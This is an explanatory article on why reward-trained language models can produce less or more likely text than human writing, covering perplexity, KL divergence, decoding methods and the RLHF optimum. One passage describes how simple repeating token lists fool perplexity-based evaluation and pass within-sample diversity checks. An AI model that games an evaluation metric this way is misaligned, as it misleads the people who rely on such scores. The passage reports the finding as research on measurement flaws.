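# Why reward-optimised language models produce low-likelihood text, and how it compares with human writing

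## How text is scored for likelihood and how language models are trained

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Developers first fit the model to a huge body of mostly human writing. Most developers then train it for reward. The model produces an answer, a person or a program grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more probable. This second stage changes how the model writes, seemingly in two opposite directions.

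Some reward-tuned models produce text that few people would write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that developers of "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, commonly add a reward for not switching languages partway through the working. The developers of DeepSeek R1 and Magistral both did this, presumably because the models sometimes switched. Yet software for spotting machine-written text often works because that text is too predictable. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) notes that many such detectors rely on a gap between machine and human writing in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

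Both observations can be true because "likelihood" depends on which model scores the text, whose text it is, and whether the figure is per token or for the whole text. Readers can't really check a claim that a text is "low-likelihood" unless they know all three. A passage that switches between Chinese and English may be very improbable under a model of ordinary web pages but routine under the model that wrote it. A long, conventional essay has a far lower total probability than a short burst of nonsense.

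### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate this for "I want English food", using a model that looks back only one word. They get 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.00003, where the last factor is the probability that the sentence ends after "food". With a few hundred words, the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so in practice people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

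Take "She poured the cold tea", and suppose that each word is one token. All the probabilities and entropies below are invented.

| Token | Probability, given the words before | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy at this position (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.05 | 3.00 | 5.0 |
| poured | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.2 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| cold | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.8 |
| tea | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.2 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.0000004. The log-likelihood of the sentence is the natural logarithm of that number, about −14.7. A log-likelihood is never above zero, because no probability is above one. Surprisal is the log-likelihood with the sign flipped, here about 14.7 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A high surprisal therefore means an improbable text. Dividing the log-likelihood by the five tokens gives an average of about −2.95 per token.

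Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For this sentence it is e to the power 2.95, or about 19, so the model predicts the sentence roughly as well as if it chose evenly among 19 tokens at every step. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), perplexity ranges from 1, for a model that always gives the right token probability 1, to infinity, for a model that gives it probability 0. Guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which any useful model has to beat.

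Entropy is the average surprisal of the words the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which word the author chose at that position. For example, the model might allow four words after "She poured the cold": "water" with probability 0.5, "milk" and "coffee" with 0.2 each, and "tea" with 0.1. The entropy at that position is then 1.2 nats. "Tea" has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, so it is less predictable than the model's own choice would be on average. Over all five positions, entropy averages about 3.2 nats and surprisal 2.95, so the sentence as a whole is slightly more predictable than the model's own choices would be.

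Mudireddy and colleagues call that average along one string the empirical entropy. It varies from string to string, and its expected value over the model's own random outputs equals the model's true entropy per token. A model with low entropy gives much the same text each time it is asked the same thing.

A sentence's likelihood also depends on which model scores it. If a second invented model, fitted mostly to recipes, gave the same five words probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sentence would be fifty times as probable as under the first model, and its perplexity would drop from 19 to just under 9.

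Whether likelihood is measured per token or over the whole text matters at least as much. A 500-token memo with an average surprisal of 1.5 nats per token is much more predictable per token than the sentence about tea, but its total surprisal is 750 nats against 14.7, so the whole memo is far less probable. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example that any model will assign *War and Peace* a much smaller likelihood than *The Little Prince* because *War and Peace* is longer.

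Per-token figures can mislead when two scoring models split text into tokens differently. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) considers a model trained on only one language that has to score text in another language with an unfamiliar script. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks the text into tiny units, down to single bytes. This raises the token count and lowers the average surprisal per token, so the perplexity looks better even though the model hasn't learned the language.

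The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, which stays the same however the text is split into tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as the average surprisal per token times the number of tokens per byte, divided by ln 2 to turn nats into bits. "She poured the cold tea" is 23 bytes long, so its score under the first model is about 0.92 bits per byte.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte as a measure that is independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes this because the result still depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes per byte and how many bits the model spends on each. The objection seems right, but dividing by bytes still serves its main purpose, which is to prevent a tokenizer from improving the average score just by splitting the text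 into more tokens. Two models with different tokenizers are still different models, and their total bits may differ for that reason alone. Using the same scoring model throughout a comparison avoids this problem.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The measures so far score one text at a time. To compare two whole distributions, such as human writing and a model's output, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over texts drawn from the first distribution, of each text's log-probability under the first minus its log-probability under the second. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, and most of what follows about reward training depends on that asymmetry.

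Which of two models is further from human writing can depend on the order in which the KL divergence compares the model with human text. Suppose people finish a certain sentence with "tea" 50% of the time, "coffee" 49.9% and "gravel" 0.1%. The first model writes "tea" 98.9% of the time, "coffee" 1% and "gravel" 0.1%. The second writes "gravel" 50% of the time and "tea" and "coffee" 25% each. With human text first, the divergence is 1.61 nats for the first model and 0.69 for the second. With the model first, the figures are 0.64 and 2.76.

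With human text first (the forward direction), the samples are things people wrote, and the divergence is large when the model gives them little probability, so a model is penalised for failing to cover human text. With the model first (the reverse direction), the samples are the model's own, and the divergence is large when they have low probability under the other distribution, typically a frozen reference model. The reverse divergence penalises omissions only lightly. If the model in the example gave "coffee" zero probability, the reverse divergence would rise only to about 0.69 nats, while the forward one would be infinite.

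Researchers call the forward tendency "mode-covering" and the reverse tendency "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of probable outputs. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates them by fitting a single bell curve to a target with more than one hump. The forward fit keeps some probability under every hump, while the reverse fit settles on one. The fits differ largely because a single bell curve cannot match that target. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) analyses a simpler setting in which the model can match the target exactly, so both directions should in principle end at the same distribution. During training, however, the reverse direction moves probability more aggressively and quickly removes it from outputs that are unlikely under the target. The choice of direction therefore matters when a model is too limited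 to match its target or when training stops early, and at least one of these conditions very likely holds for real language models.

The two directions of KL divergence correspond to two ways of training. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows that training on a fixed set of texts minimises the forward divergence from those texts to the model. The loss and the divergence differ only by the entropy of the texts, which the model can't affect. When reward training includes a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model, it minimises the reverse divergence, measured on the model's own samples, from the model to a version of the reference model reweighted by the reward. Some reward training has no KL penalty, and this equivalence doesn't hold for it.

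### What each training stage scores

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most computation. The model is trained on text from a large corpus, mostly human writing from the web. The loss is the model's surprisal at each next token, so every token contributes, and the model generates no text of its own. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way such text tends to continue. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then runs on into stray facts about other politicians, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

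Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the user instead of just continuing the text. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers compute it only on the tokens of the answer. Both stages train the model to imitate text, but the source of the fine-tuning text has changed. The recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models such as GPT-4o. A fine-tuned model may therefore closely imitate text that no person wrote.

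In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model trains on text it writes itself. People first compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a KL penalty. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The language model has no human-written answer as a target at this stage, so only the reward model's scores and the KL penalty can push its wording toward human writing.

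Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same goal without a separate reward model and without fresh samples. It works on a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to one prompt. For each answer, take the log-likelihood under the model in training minus the log-likelihood under the reference model. Call the results *c* for the chosen answer and *r* for the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

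−ln σ(β(*c* − *r*)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how tightly the reference model holds the new one. The loss falls as the gap between *c* and *r* widens. These are whole-text log-likelihoods, summed over tokens, although some variants average them instead. The answers often come from neither people nor the model in training. For both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models of 2025, developers took the chosen answers from a model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from its much smaller sibling with 0.6 billion.

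Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still trains the model on text it generates, but replaces the reward model with a check. Lambert's example asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes its working and puts a final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check runs the code against known inputs and outputs. Training repeats the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. In the plain version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the working doesn't have to be readable or even correct. Many developers add small rewards for keeping to a format, and some add one for staying in one language. Many also leave out the KL penalty.

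Developers rarely run these stages once each and in order. For DeepSeek R1, they began with over 100,000 samples of reasoning from an earlier reward-trained model, ran RLVR, and filtered the outputs into a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. After fine-tuning on those, they ran a last round of reinforcement learning with both verifiable rewards and reward models. Several 2026 recipes, including those for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, end with on-policy distillation. In this method, the model being trained writes text, and the training signal is the likelihood of that text's tokens under specialist "teacher" models.

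The term "reference model" can therefore refer to different models. According to Lambert, it is most often the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Such a model may assign low probability to ordinary human prose and high probability to text that is already somewhat unlike anything people write.

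## How likely human writing is, and what imitation training reproduces

People don't write the most probable text. Under a model trained on human writing, the most probable continuations are dull and often repeat one phrase over and over. Researchers had measured this by 2019 in models trained only by imitation, so reward training can't be the original cause.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with about 760 million parameters. They took web pages the model hadn't trained on, gave it up to 40 tokens from the start of each, and had it continue to a maximum of 200 tokens. They then used the same model to score the likelihood of its own 5,000 passages and of the human text. The scores depended heavily on the decoding method, the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities.

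Pure sampling draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends each of several partial texts with every possible next token, then keeps the few with the highest total probability.

Other methods sample from an altered distribution. Suppose again that "She poured the cold" continues with "water" (0.5), "milk" (0.2), "coffee" (0.2) or "tea" (0.1). Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales, so a temperature *t* of 0.5 increases the probability of "water" to 0.74 and reduces that of "tea" to 0.03. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9, that set is "water", "milk" and "coffee", so "tea" is never sampled.

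| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Average surprisal (nats per token) | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 1.93 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 2.33 | 0.66% |
| Human | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |
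| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |

Text from beam search had more than 2 nats per token lower surprisal than human text. Given a news item about unicorns in the Andes, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling gave surprisal 0.6 nats per token higher than human text and produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Nucleus sampling came closest to human text, although the researchers could tune *p* to bring its surprisal close.

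The surprisal of human text also rose and fell from one token to the next and rarely stayed low for long, while the beam search text settled into a run of tokens that the model gave probabilities near 1.

Even a perfect model of human writing would have a most likely text that almost nobody writes. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of a hundred tosses is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 0.51 nats per toss. A sequence with 60 heads averages 0.67 nats per toss and is about 11 million times less probable, but there are around 10²⁸ such sequences, so the tosses usually produce one of these or something close. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people stay away from the most predictable wording because they avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but human writing would differ from the most probable text even if they didn't.

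Searching more widely for the most likely text can produce worse output. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reviews a series of studies that found this with wider beam searches, and many of the researchers blamed a bias toward short sentences. Each extra token can only lower a text's total log-likelihood, so a text that stops early often scores higher. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, GPT-2 Large usually ended the passage immediately after the prompt.

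### Where well-rated text lies

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether readers like probable text. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 texts that covered a wide range of log-likelihoods under GPT-2 Large. Ratings improved as whole-text log-likelihood rose to about −58, then fell as it rose further, a decline they call the "likelihood trap". A log-likelihood of −58 is about −1.9 per token for a 30-token text, the length they used in their main experiments. One prompt about the Atlanta Falcons had a reasonable continuation at −74 and another at −14 that mostly copied the prompt.

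Fewer than 0.5% of the model's random samples were probable enough to fall in the trap, so the trap mainly affects methods that seek out probable text. The turning point is a rough estimate from only 100 texts, and it differs slightly from the typical likelihood of human writing. At Holtzman's average of 2.52 nats per token, 30 tokens of human text would have a log-likelihood of about −75. The prompts differed, but readers may well prefer text slightly more predictable than the average web page.

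Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of human language. Nobody knows that entropy exactly, so they used a model's entropy instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on stories, estimated its entropy from 100 samples per prompt, and asked people to rate human stories and stories generated with several decoding methods. The surprisal of the human stories and the top-rated machine stories clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories had far lower surprisal. The pattern was the same when surprisal was divided by length.

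This is decent evidence against very probable text but weaker evidence about improbable text, because several of the decoding methods search for high probability and only pure sampling leaves the model's distribution unchanged. The worst stories were therefore more likely to be too predictable than too strange.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the same idea to single words. In human text, each word's surprisal tends to be close to the entropy at that position, given the preceding words. This is consistent with surprisal varying from word to word, because entropy varies too. Entropy is higher after "She poured the", which many words could follow, than after "the United States of", which very few could.

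These results all date from 2022 or earlier, and most are on GPT-2. Nobody seems to have rerun Holtzman's full comparison on base models from 2025 or 2026, but there is narrower evidence that the loops persist. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports a repetition rate of 26.6% for a language model under greedy search and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens where a loop began cut those rates to 10.8% and 0.7%, so a small change at the start of a loop is often enough to prevent it.

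Tuned models also loop. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck while working in Cursor, a coding tool, but says such failures are uncommon. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs when models ran without their usual chat format. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that greedy search is still widely used despite such failures.

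### Why next-token training covers human text

Imitation training minimises the forward KL divergence from human writing to the model, which penalises giving too little probability to any kind of text people write. Suppose people end a sentence with "gravel" once in a thousand times and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion. Each time "gravel" appears in training, the loss is 13.8 nats higher than it would be at one in a thousand, and the update raises the word's probability. The extra probability must come from other continuations, such as "tea" and "coffee", which people write far more often, so raising "gravel" much above one in a thousand would increase the average loss again. The average loss is lowest when the probability of each continuation matches how often people write it. The same holds for whole texts, because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

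A model that reached this minimum would be a perfect imitator, so its random samples would follow the same distribution as human writing. Any scoring model would then give its samples and human writing the same average log-likelihood, per token or per whole text. If the imitator were also the scoring model, its average surprisal on human text would equal the entropy of its samples. Individual samples would still vary in likelihood, as human texts do, and the imitator's single likeliest text would still be odd.

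Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, test real models for that last equality, which they call entropy calibration. A model that fails the test cannot be a perfect imitator, but an imperfect imitator can still pass, because two different distributions can have the same average.

### Why real imitators miss

Part of the trouble is that a model can leave some probability on bad tokens with little effect on its loss. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at every position, it puts 1% of its probability on tokens that make no sense there. This raises its loss on human text by only 0.01 nats per token, which is easy to miss, but a 200-token sample has an 87% chance of being spoiled by at least one senseless token.

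Holtzman and colleagues call this region the "unreliable tail". It contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have considerable probability. Some of this tail probably comes from the design of the models. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, point to the softmax bottleneck, which means the last layer can't represent every possible distribution because it has to produce probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers.

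One bad token also makes another more likely. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) shows this with simple models that count which word follows each short phrase. To avoid zero probabilities, developers spread a little probability over the whole vocabulary. Once the model samples a word from that spread, the resulting phrase is one that never appeared in its training data. The model has no counts for what follows, so it samples the next word from the same spread, and the output turns to nonsense.

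Larger neural models have a milder form of the same problem. They see only human text as context during training, but when they write, their own mistakes accumulate in the context. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on held-out human text, while the entropy of its own long samples corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2. They also proved that a small average error per token can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the entropy of long samples.

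Cao and colleagues tested whether this still happens in newer and larger models, using base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families with about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. On Wikipedia passages and stories, surprisal on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own samples kept rising. Larger models did hardly any better, except on programming code, where they improved with size.

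They argue that a model derails when it produces something it saw only once in training. More data teaches the model those items but also adds new rare ones. How fast the problem shrinks depends on how many rare items the text contains, and ordinary prose contains a great many. On the trend they describe for prose, cutting the error tenfold could take ten billion times as much data. The study is the closest thing to a modern replication of the GPT-2 results, but it covers models released up to 2024 and supports only the finding that pure sampling produces text less predictable than human writing.

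In practice few people use pure sampling. Truncation methods such as nucleus sampling cut off the tail of the distribution, and Finlayson and Koller prove that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token is one a person might have written. But truncation also rules out some sentences that people do write. If "tea" falls outside the cut, the model can't write "She poured the cold tea", so the sentence has infinite surprisal under it. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning has a similar effect, lowering entropy while raising the loss on human text.

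Text from an imitation-trained model can therefore be either more or less likely than human writing. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) compares models trained to rewrite AI text in a human style, using GPT-2 to measure perplexity. The human reference text had a perplexity of 23.69, compared with 26.69 for rewrites by BART-base, a small model, and 9.03 for those by the larger Mistral-7B. A comparison between reward-tuned and imitation-trained models can be badly misleading if it omits how each model's text was decoded.

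### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training loss for the repetition. The loss rewards a good fit over the whole distribution and pays little attention to which token comes first, yet greedy and beam search depend on the top of the list. Their remedy adds a penalty for giving probability to the wrong tokens. At each position *t* the loss becomes

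−ln *p*(*x*ₜ) − α Σ ln(1 − *p*(*c*)),

where *x*ₜ is the correct next token and the sum runs over all earlier tokens *c* in the text, except the correct one. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, giving an earlier token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the loss, and giving it 0.9 adds 2.3.

A second version corrects the model on its own output, as later reward training does. The model continues a passage, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated run of words. This training took only 1,500 updates.

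They tested both penalties on a model trained on Wikipedia articles. With greedy search, 44% of the four-word runs in the ordinary model's continuations were repeats, against 0.6% in human text. Using the two penalties together reduced this to 5.8% with greedy search, and to 1.3% with beam search. Perplexity on human text rose only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the penalised model's beam search output to the ordinary model's 82% of the time. They preferred it to the ordinary model's nucleus sampling output 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant.

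The experiment shows that two models can predict human text almost equally well and still produce very different text under greedy search. It doesn't show that the likelihood loss alone causes the problem, because even a model that imitated human writing perfectly would produce atypical text if decoding searched for its most likely output.

The repair also has side effects. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the first version can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. Lowering the probability of a repeated token necessarily raises the probability of others. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) found, in a test on GPT-2 with greedy search, that repeated four-word runs within a text fell from 58% to 0.4%, but separate texts overlapped more with one another.

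### Low perplexity without natural text

Researchers also grade generated text by measuring its perplexity under a separate, frozen model, treating low perplexity as a sign of quality. Some still use GPT-2 as the scoring model. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), for example, uses it to compare personal stories with AI rewrites of them.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show how easily this measure goes wrong. They studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps rather than writing it token by token. Calculating exact likelihoods for these models usually takes too much computation, so developers rely on the perplexity of the samples under another model.

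The average surprisal of generated text under the scoring model equals the generator's entropy plus the KL divergence from the generator to the scoring model. A generator trained to minimise this surprisal can therefore lower it by becoming less varied. In ordinary imitation training, the entropy term is that of human text, so the model cannot change it. A generator that always produces the scoring model's single most likely text has the lowest possible average surprisal, lower even than an exact copy of the scoring model.

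To test this, Franca and Tong built generators with no training. One lists the 400 most common tokens in a web corpus in order of frequency, then starts again. Its output is always the same, beginning with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of", "and". Over 1,024 tokens, it had a perplexity of 19.6 under GPT-2 Large, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than 11 of the 12 trained models they tested. On a news corpus, a repeating cycle of 64 common tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, far below the 56.9 of the real text.

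The list is gibberish, so the first pass through it must have a very low likelihood under GPT-2. The model can presumably predict the later passes by copying. If their loss is close to zero, the first pass averaged about 7.6 nats per token, which is higher than the average over the whole text.

Developers often check the variety of words within each sample to detect such tricks. The cycle passed that check too, because its words were more varied than those in the real text. Measures that compare a whole collection of samples with the real corpus detected it. An ordinary token-by-token model scored best overall on those measures, with a perplexity of 35.3, twice that of real text. Of the trained models, the one with the lowest perplexity, 19.3, scored worst.

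## Why maximising reward can lower or raise likelihood

The target of reward training with a KL penalty is the reference model's distribution, reweighted by the reward. The formula for this target shows when training makes the tuned model's text less or more likely under the reference model.

### The objective and its optimum

Call the reference model *p* and the model in training π, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward for a whole reply *y* to some fixed prompt. Training tries to maximise

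E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π, *p*),

where E is the average over replies that π writes and KL(π, *p*) is the reverse divergence, from the tuned model to the reference model. The constant β is the price of drifting. At β = 1, one nat of divergence costs as much as one point of reward.

The distribution that maximises this is

π\*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible replies and makes the probabilities add up to one.

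The proof in Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no calculus. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β(ln π\*(*y*) − ln *p*(*y*) + ln *Z*). Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the two ln *p* terms and leaves β ln *Z* − β KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal solution. Penalised reward training therefore minimises the reverse KL divergence to π\*.

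The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and control theory in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference model has four possible replies to a prompt, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5, and that β = 1. The reference model writes A 70 times as often as D. D's reward is five points higher than A's, which multiplies D's odds relative to A by e⁵, or about 148. The tuned model therefore writes D about 2.1 times as often as A. Adding ten points to every reply's reward would leave the tuned model unchanged, because only differences in reward matter.

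In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this calculation as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the strength of the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 70 to 1 against D, and the evidence favours D by 148 to 1. This interpretation is most literal when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a reply is inoffensive. With that reward and β = 1, the optimal model's distribution over replies is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the reply being inoffensive.

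They use this to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, if there is a single best reply, the optimal model writes that reply every time, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. This collapse is therefore a separate problem from reward hacking. They also point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence term.

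That conclusion looks too strong now. Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty and still got usable models, presumably because training stops long before the optimum. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Neither point changes the formula for the optimum.

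### How training code charges the penalty

Nobody can compute KL(π, *p*) exactly for a real model, because it is an average over every possible text. Training code estimates it from the texts that the model has just written. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual recipe. The reward arrives once, at the end of the reply, and each token *t* along the way carries a charge of

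β(ln π(*y*ₜ) − ln *p*(*y*ₜ)),

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Added up over the reply, the charges come to β times the difference between its log-likelihoods under the two models.

The penalty applies when tuning makes a text more probable than it was under the reference model, so it doesn't forbid improbable text. If the tuned model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gave 0.1, writing "tea" incurs a penalty of 1.61β. If the probabilities are the other way round, the penalty is −1.61β, which adds to the reward. A word with a probability of one in a thousand under both models incurs no penalty.

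*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls this log-ratio K1 and compares it with a popular alternative, K3. K3 is *s* − 1 − ln *s*, where *s* = *p*(*y*ₜ)/π(*y*ₜ). It has the same average as K1 but varies less and is never negative. For "tea", K3 is 0.81 in the first case and 2.39 in the second.

Developers also differ in whether they subtract the estimate from the reward or add it directly to the training loss. Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives updates that on average follow the true gradient of the penalty. K1 in the loss has no effect on average, because its average gradient is zero. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1, uses K3 in the loss. At each position, the average gradient of K3 in the loss is that of the forward divergence, from the reference model to the tuned one, so this kind of training isn't aimed exactly at π\*.

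Shah and colleagues tested the combinations on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to collapse. Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward, the unbiased choice, produced better models, even on science questions outside the training material. So π\* is best treated as the target of penalised training, which real runs miss by an amount that depends partly on which estimator is used and where.

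### Average surprisal is KL divergence plus entropy

For any reply *y*, the surprisal under the reference model splits into two parts:

−ln *p*(*y*) = ln(π(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) − ln π(*y*).

Averaged over the tuned model's own replies, the first part becomes KL(π, *p*) and the second becomes the entropy of π. So

average surprisal of π's text under *p* = KL(π, *p*) + entropy of π.

Franca and Tong used this relation to produce misleading perplexity scores. Here, the reference model is the scoring model. The relation holds for any π, whether or not training reached the optimum. All quantities are for the whole reply.

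Before training, π equals *p*, so the KL divergence is zero and the average surprisal is the entropy of *p*. Training increases the KL divergence and usually reduces the entropy of π. The text becomes less likely only if the KL divergence grows by more than the entropy shrinks.

Maximising reward over the same four replies can lower or raise likelihood, depending on the rewards. The table compares the rewards above with a second set, in which A gets 2 points and the others get 0, using β = 1 for both.

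| | Reference model | Tuned, rewards 0, 1, 2, 5 | Tuned, rewards 2, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.945 |
| Probability of B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.037 |
| Probability of C | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Probability of D | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.002 |
| KL divergence from the reference model (nats) | 0 | 1.52 | 0.19 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.25 |
| Average surprisal under the reference model (nats) | 0.83 | 2.82 | 0.44 |

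With the first set of rewards, average surprisal more than triples. Entropy also rises, because the reward makes rare replies about as probable as the common one. The second set gives higher rewards to replies that were already more likely under the reference model. This small example of sharpening lowers entropy by 0.58 nats, while the divergence adds back only 0.19, so the text becomes more likely.

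Tuning can make text both less varied and less likely. If β drops to 0.5 with the first set of rewards, the tuned model writes D, the reference model's least likely reply, 97% of the time. Its entropy is 0.16 nats, far below the reference model's 0.83, but the average surprisal rises to 4.53 because the KL divergence is now 4.36.

A developer who watches only the KL divergence also cannot tell whether likelihood rose or fell. The coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an average surprisal of 67.3 nats over a hundred tosses. Changing it to land heads 50% of the time gives a KL divergence of 2.0 nats from the original coin and raises average surprisal, measured under the original coin's probabilities, by 4.1 nats. Changing it to 70% gives a nearly equal divergence of 2.2 nats but lowers average surprisal by 4.1 nats.

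Whether maximising reward raises or lowers likelihood depends on how reward and likelihood are correlated across replies. As β falls from a very large value, the target moves away from the reference model. At first, average surprisal rises if the higher-reward replies among the reference model's samples tend to be less likely, and falls if they tend to be more likely. At any β, the rate at which average surprisal changes as 1/β grows equals the covariance of reward and surprisal over the tuned model's current replies. The sign of this covariance can change as β falls, because the replies change too.

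### What happens as β goes to zero

As the penalty for drifting from the reference model falls, the optimum concentrates on the replies with the highest reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) specifies that these are the best replies among those the reference model supports. In practice this excludes very little, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability. If a single reply is best, entropy goes to zero and the average surprisal becomes the surprisal of that reply. In the four-reply example, that is 4.61 nats if the best reply is D and 0.36 if it is A.

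When a reward only marks answers right or wrong, many replies can tie for the highest reward. Dymetman shows that, with a vanishing penalty, the optimum is then the reference model restricted to correct replies, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If B and D were the correct replies, B would have a probability of 95% and D 5%, keeping their original ratio of 20 to 1. Average surprisal would rise from 0.83 to 1.75 nats. If A and C were correct instead, it would fall from 0.83 to 0.59 nats. Likelihood rises if the reference model's correct replies are, on average, more likely than its wrong ones, and falls if they are less likely.

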